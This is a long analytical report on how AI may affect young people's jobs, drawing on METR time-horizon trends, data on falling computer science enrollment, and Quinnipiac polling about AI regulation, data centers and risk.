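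The difference is smaller than it looks for Gen Z, whose members will be between about 32 and 43 in 2040, with decades of work ahead of them. Full automation by 2040 would also fall within the 20 years that Pew asked about. In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Karger and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047.

These dates are not forecasts of job losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did forecast losses in 2025, saying AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. His forecast depends on employers adopting AI about as fast as it improves.

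### Why adoption could take longer

Many researchers who expect AI to keep improving quickly doubt that employers will change as quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology but argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

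The economists in Karger's panel gave a similar reason for expecting only modest growth. They most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) applied this view to jobs. Narayanan argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the jobs of the future will be radically different. In this view, AI will mostly amplify what people can do, so these are good years for building skills that complement it. This is more hopeful than Quinnipiac's headline, but it offers little comfort to a 22-year-old whose chosen occupation changes.

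Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Similarly, when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

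Most office jobs include some work of this kind. If AI stays weak at it, employers will still need people, and the argument about customer demand will still apply. But beginners usually get the work that is easiest to specify and check, so even on this view they are more exposed than their managers.

### How far AI has moved since the poll

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, more than three working days, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the eight months since Quinnipiac's interviews would have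 made them almost five times as long:

2^(8 / 3.6) = 4.7

The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, rather than 27.

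Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains are all beyond 30 minutes, which makes them more impressive.

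Time horizons also cast doubt on some of the forecasts from Karger's panel. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance. In that scenario, AI can do half of all one-day freelance software jobs by 2030, but it already seems to have reached roughly that level, four years early. The comparison is inexact because METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs and the panel counted a capability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios also covered physical work, but even Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by next year, and the moderate scenario had them washing dishes that fast by 2030.

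The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart covers programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. If a model finishes a three-day task only half the time, an employer may need someone to check whether each attempt succeeded.

The employment records are limited in a different way, because they cover only the past. Even the American payroll data end in June 2026, and the Danish data are much older. So far, the records suggest that most employers change their hiring gradually after a new tool appears. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, but it doesn't show what will happen if AI becomes able to do whole jobs.

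For example, suppose the 100 web designers build sites that each require ten equally long tasks, AI takes over the tasks one at a time at almost no cost, and the elasticity of demand is 1. When AI does five of the tasks, each designer builds twice as many sites, the price halves, sales double and all 100 designers keep their jobs. When AI does nine, each designer builds ten times as many sites as at the start, and all 100 still have jobs. When AI does all ten, every designer loses their job. Real demand would probably weaken sooner, as customers ran out of uses for websites, but no one could predict the job losses at the tenth step from employment figures for the first nine.

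## What young people have done and what they want from government

Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% between fall 2025 and fall 2026, while total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%. These figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which uses records that colleges send to the nonprofit Clearinghouse.

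Enrollment is a useful check on what young people say they fear, because choosing a major has consequences for a student that answering a poll does not. Enrollment and stated opinion don't always change together. Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, points out that American opinion of college has changed far more than enrollment has.

| Change from fall 2025 to fall 2026 | Computer and information science (%) | Health (%) | All fields (%) |
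| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −12.4 | +6.2 | +0.3 (public), 0.0 (private nonprofit) |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | −12.3 | +4.3 | +1.2 |
| Graduate students | −10.4 | +2.0 | −1.6 |

These early numbers come from the roughly 46% of institutions that had sent data, covering nearly eight million students, and final figures are due in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). The Clearinghouse compares the same colleges from year to year, so the drop doesn't come from a change in which colleges took part. The final figure may differ by a point or two but is very unlikely to show growth.

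Computing was already shrinking a year earlier. Enrollment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1% in fall 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Together the two drops come to nearly a fifth:

1 − 0.919 × 0.876 = 0.195

The decline follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% to 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive* (2026). That was still almost twice the 2015 number. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class.

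### Where the students went

Health gained the most among the fields the Clearinghouse highlighted. Because health has more students than computing, a smaller percentage gain can represent as many people. If it had twice as many students, its 6.2% growth at four-year colleges would match the number that computing lost. But these totals don't track individual students. Most computing students are men and most nursing students are women, so relatively few would-be programmers have probably switched to nursing. More likely, several fields each took in some of them.

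Some students may be switching to engineering. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that enrollment in health care and engineering majors rose by about 3% on average in the 2025–26 academic year. Some of the new engineering students may still be studying computing, since colleges usually count computer engineering as engineering.

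Fewer students are majoring in computing, but many from other fields want to learn some of it. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who is minoring in AI because it gives her "an edge". The number of incoming computer science majors at Northwestern University has started to shrink, but the department is teaching more students from other fields and trying to hire three more professors.

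Class enrollments fit that account. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, collected course records from 1,019 colleges. At the average college, enrollment in computer science classes fell by about 4.6% in 2025–26, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. That is a little over half the fall in majors, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because an average across colleges gives small colleges as much weight as large ones.

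There is little evidence of a move to the skilled trades. Community colleges, which teach many of these trades, were the only sector of higher education where enrollment grew in fall 2026. But they also teach students who plan to transfer to a four-year college, so their total enrollment doesn't show how many chose plumbing or welding. Their growth also slowed from 3.1% in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), to 1.2% in the fall.

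### How many students say AI changed their plans

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, surveyed 3,801 college students aged 18 to 59. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% had already changed their major because of AI's potential impact. Men were more likely to have done so than women (21% versus 12%), as were students working toward a two-year associate degree compared with those seeking a bachelor's degree (19% versus 13%).

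Many more had considered switching majors. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of technology students had given at least a fair amount of thought to switching because of AI, compared with 54% in business, 54% in the humanities and 52% in engineering. The share was highest among students in vocational fields, at 71%, so choosing a practical course evidently doesn't end the worry.

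The 16% is hard to reconcile with the enrollment records. If about one undergraduate in twenty studied computing before the decline (a rough guess), losing a fifth of them over two years amounts to 1% of all undergraduates. Most of the changes students reported must therefore have been between other fields, or have been offset by students moving the other way. Students may also credit AI with a decision they made for several reasons. Gallup also recruited respondents from an opt-in online panel, which is a weaker basis for national percentages than the random samples it uses for most of its polls.

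Gallup also didn't establish how AI had influenced people's choices. A student might leave accounting because AI can do it, or leave history for data science to work with AI. In the same survey, 14% of bachelor's students cited preparing for AI and other new technology as an important reason for enrolling in college, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of student views on AI in computing education, asked high school students whether generative AI had affected their decision about studying computer science or something similar. Of the 80 who answered, 11% said it had influenced them positively and 10% negatively. Those percentages represent about nine and eight students, too few to infer much about the country.

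Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* describes a survey in which 69% of people who were rethinking their careers gave as a reason their fear that AI would replace the job they wanted. In the same group, 57% said that AI was reshaping the job, and 36% said that they had learned new AI skills. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason.

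### Fear of AI or a weak technology job market?

A student who drops computer science may fear what AI will do, or may have noticed that last year's graduates can't find work. The technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic boom would have discouraged students even without AI. The two motives overlap, because AI may be one cause of the weak hiring.

Goldman's study is the most direct attempt to link enrollment to AI. Its economists gave more than 180 majors a risk score based on how easily AI could displace people in the jobs recent graduates held between 2022 and 2024. Computer science, statistics, and management and quantitative methods scored highest, while pharmacy, nursing and education were among the safest. In 2025–26, for the first time, enrollment fell in riskier majors relative to safer ones by more than chance would explain.

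However, the decline was concentrated in majors that led to jobs with both a high AI risk and weak recent growth, according to a copy of Goldman's note on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Enrollment in those majors fell by just over 1% on average, but it fell by more than 10% in both computer science and computer programming. Because the jobs had both problems, the pattern doesn't show whether students were responding to AI risk or weak job growth.

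If students are avoiding AI itself, enrollment should also be falling in fields that are exposed to AI but still offer good jobs. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organization, suggests that it isn't. EIG ranked degrees by applying the Eloundou exposure ratings to the jobs that graduates held before generative AI. It found that enrollment in the most exposed fifth of degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrollment fell between 2024 and 2025, but growth in engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, made up for it.

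The two studies differ partly because they classify engineering differently. Goldman's score is meant to capture jobs that AI could take over, and it places engineering among the majors with a low risk of displacement. The major's growth therefore looks like students moving to safer fields. EIG rates engineering as highly exposed because its score covers any job whose tasks AI could speed up, so the same growth looks like indifference to AI. Neither study shows what 18-year-olds believe about engineering.

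EIG also tested whether enrollment grew more slowly between 2024 and 2025 in degrees more exposed to AI. The slope was negative, at 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is weak evidence that students are avoiding those degrees, and the result probably depends heavily on computer science. The steeper fall in computing enrollment in 2026 might make the result significant, but a result that depends on one field would be poor evidence of a broader pattern.

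Light's research is consistent with this. In Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, he says the types of courses students take have changed very little since ChatGPT's release, although AI can do much of what students learn to do in computing, economics and statistics courses. His data run to the end of fall 2025.

A fall that starts in 2025 could be a normal delayed response to the technology slump that began around 2022, so its timing doesn't settle what caused it. Pierfrancesco Mei, the Goldman economist, notes that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in the job market, because they first have to see how graduates fare and can't easily undo early choices. He thinks publicity about AI may be speeding up the adjustment.

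Graduate enrollment is harder to interpret because the government introduced new caps on graduate student loans this academic year. Enrollment in master's programs fell by 3.7% across all fields. According to Palmer and Knott, Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told reporters that the data don't show whether the caps were responsible. Graduate computing enrollment still fell much more than the general decline, by 10.4%.

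Young computer science graduates had not left the field in large numbers by 2024. EIG found that the share working in computer and mathematical occupations was less than a percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. But some may have been unemployed while waiting for a job in their field, and a comparison of occupations would miss them.

The weak market for junior programmers, whatever its causes, probably explains more of the enrollment decline than a general fear of AI, which should have reduced enrollment in business and statistics too. But AI's progress is most visible in coding, so students may be judging it there first.

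### Regulation and data centers

Graduates booed mentions of AI at some commencement speeches in 2026. Polls give a better idea of what young people want done, because nobody can tell from booing how many people in a crowd agreed, or whether they were angry about jobs, cheating or the speaker's timing.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked adults whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, whether the people leading its development represented their interests, and whether they would support an AI data center in their community. The table shows estimates of how adults older than Gen Z answered and a test of the gap between them and Gen Z, using the same assumptions about the sample as before.

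| March 2026 | Gen Z (%) | All adults (%) | Older than Gen Z, estimated (%) | Gap ÷ standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 78 | 74 | 73 | 1.3 |
| People leading AI development don't represent my interests | 52 | 47 | 46 | 1.3 |
| Oppose an AI data center in my community | 74 | 65 | 63 | 2.7 |

Gen Z clearly differed from older adults only on data centers. Between 74% and 78% of each generation from Gen Z to Baby Boomers said government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Nationally, that share had risen from 69% in April 2025. The gap between the parties was far larger than the gap between generations, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanting more regulation. Millennials were the most negative generation about whose interests AI's developers represent, at 56%, while 39% of Gen Z felt they didn't know enough to say.

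Quinnipiac offered data center opponents of all ages three possible reasons for their view, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Jobs came up only among supporters, 77% of whom gave job creation as a reason, so opposition to data centers isn't a sign of fear about jobs.

Gen Z was also more opposed than adults overall to the military using AI for surveillance (58% compared with 44%). Among Gen Z, 43% wanted a complete ban on AI-generated images and audio in political ads, compared with 38% of all adults. Quinnipiac's closest question to workplace rules was whether people would be willing to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, and 82% of Gen Z and 80% of all adults said they would not.

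### Quinnipiac's September polls

By September 2026, public debate had turned to the risk of losing control of AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

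Ninety-one percent of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Questions like these tend to attract high support because they mention a benefit most people want, although the second also mentioned a drawback.

When asked to choose among four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of adults chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down, for a total of 77%. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

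The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 53%, barely changed since March. These national figures don't show what Gen Z wanted in September, or whether the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities had changed from 70% in March.

A day earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Voters trusted the Democratic Party more than the Republican Party to handle AI, by 42% to 29%. But 16% had no opinion, the largest share on any of the seven issues, so many voters may not yet see AI as a partisan issue. They also may not base their votes on it, since AI ranked far below the cost of living in the Yale poll earlier in the year. When Axios and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 which party they trusted more to bring down the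 cost of living, the most common answer was neither (36%), followed by the Democrats (26%) and the Republicans (22%), according to Talev.

### Policies for people who lose work

People who told Quinnipiac in March that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI may have wanted limits on automation to protect jobs, or something unrelated to jobs, such as labels on fake videos. The poll didn't ask about retraining, income support or restrictions on replacing workers, so its results can't show which of these Gen Z would favor.

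In the UC Merced experiment, warnings about AI didn't change adults' support for retraining or a universal basic income. People may not connect a fear about the job market with a particular policy, or they may already have firm views on welfare spending.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026), released in April, Americans thought it important for colleges to teach students how to use AI but were skeptical about its effect on students' ability to learn. Such teaching might help a graduate compete for a job, but it wouldn't create more openings.

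Some early policy efforts have aimed to measure job loss. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report. Neither would track reduced hiring.
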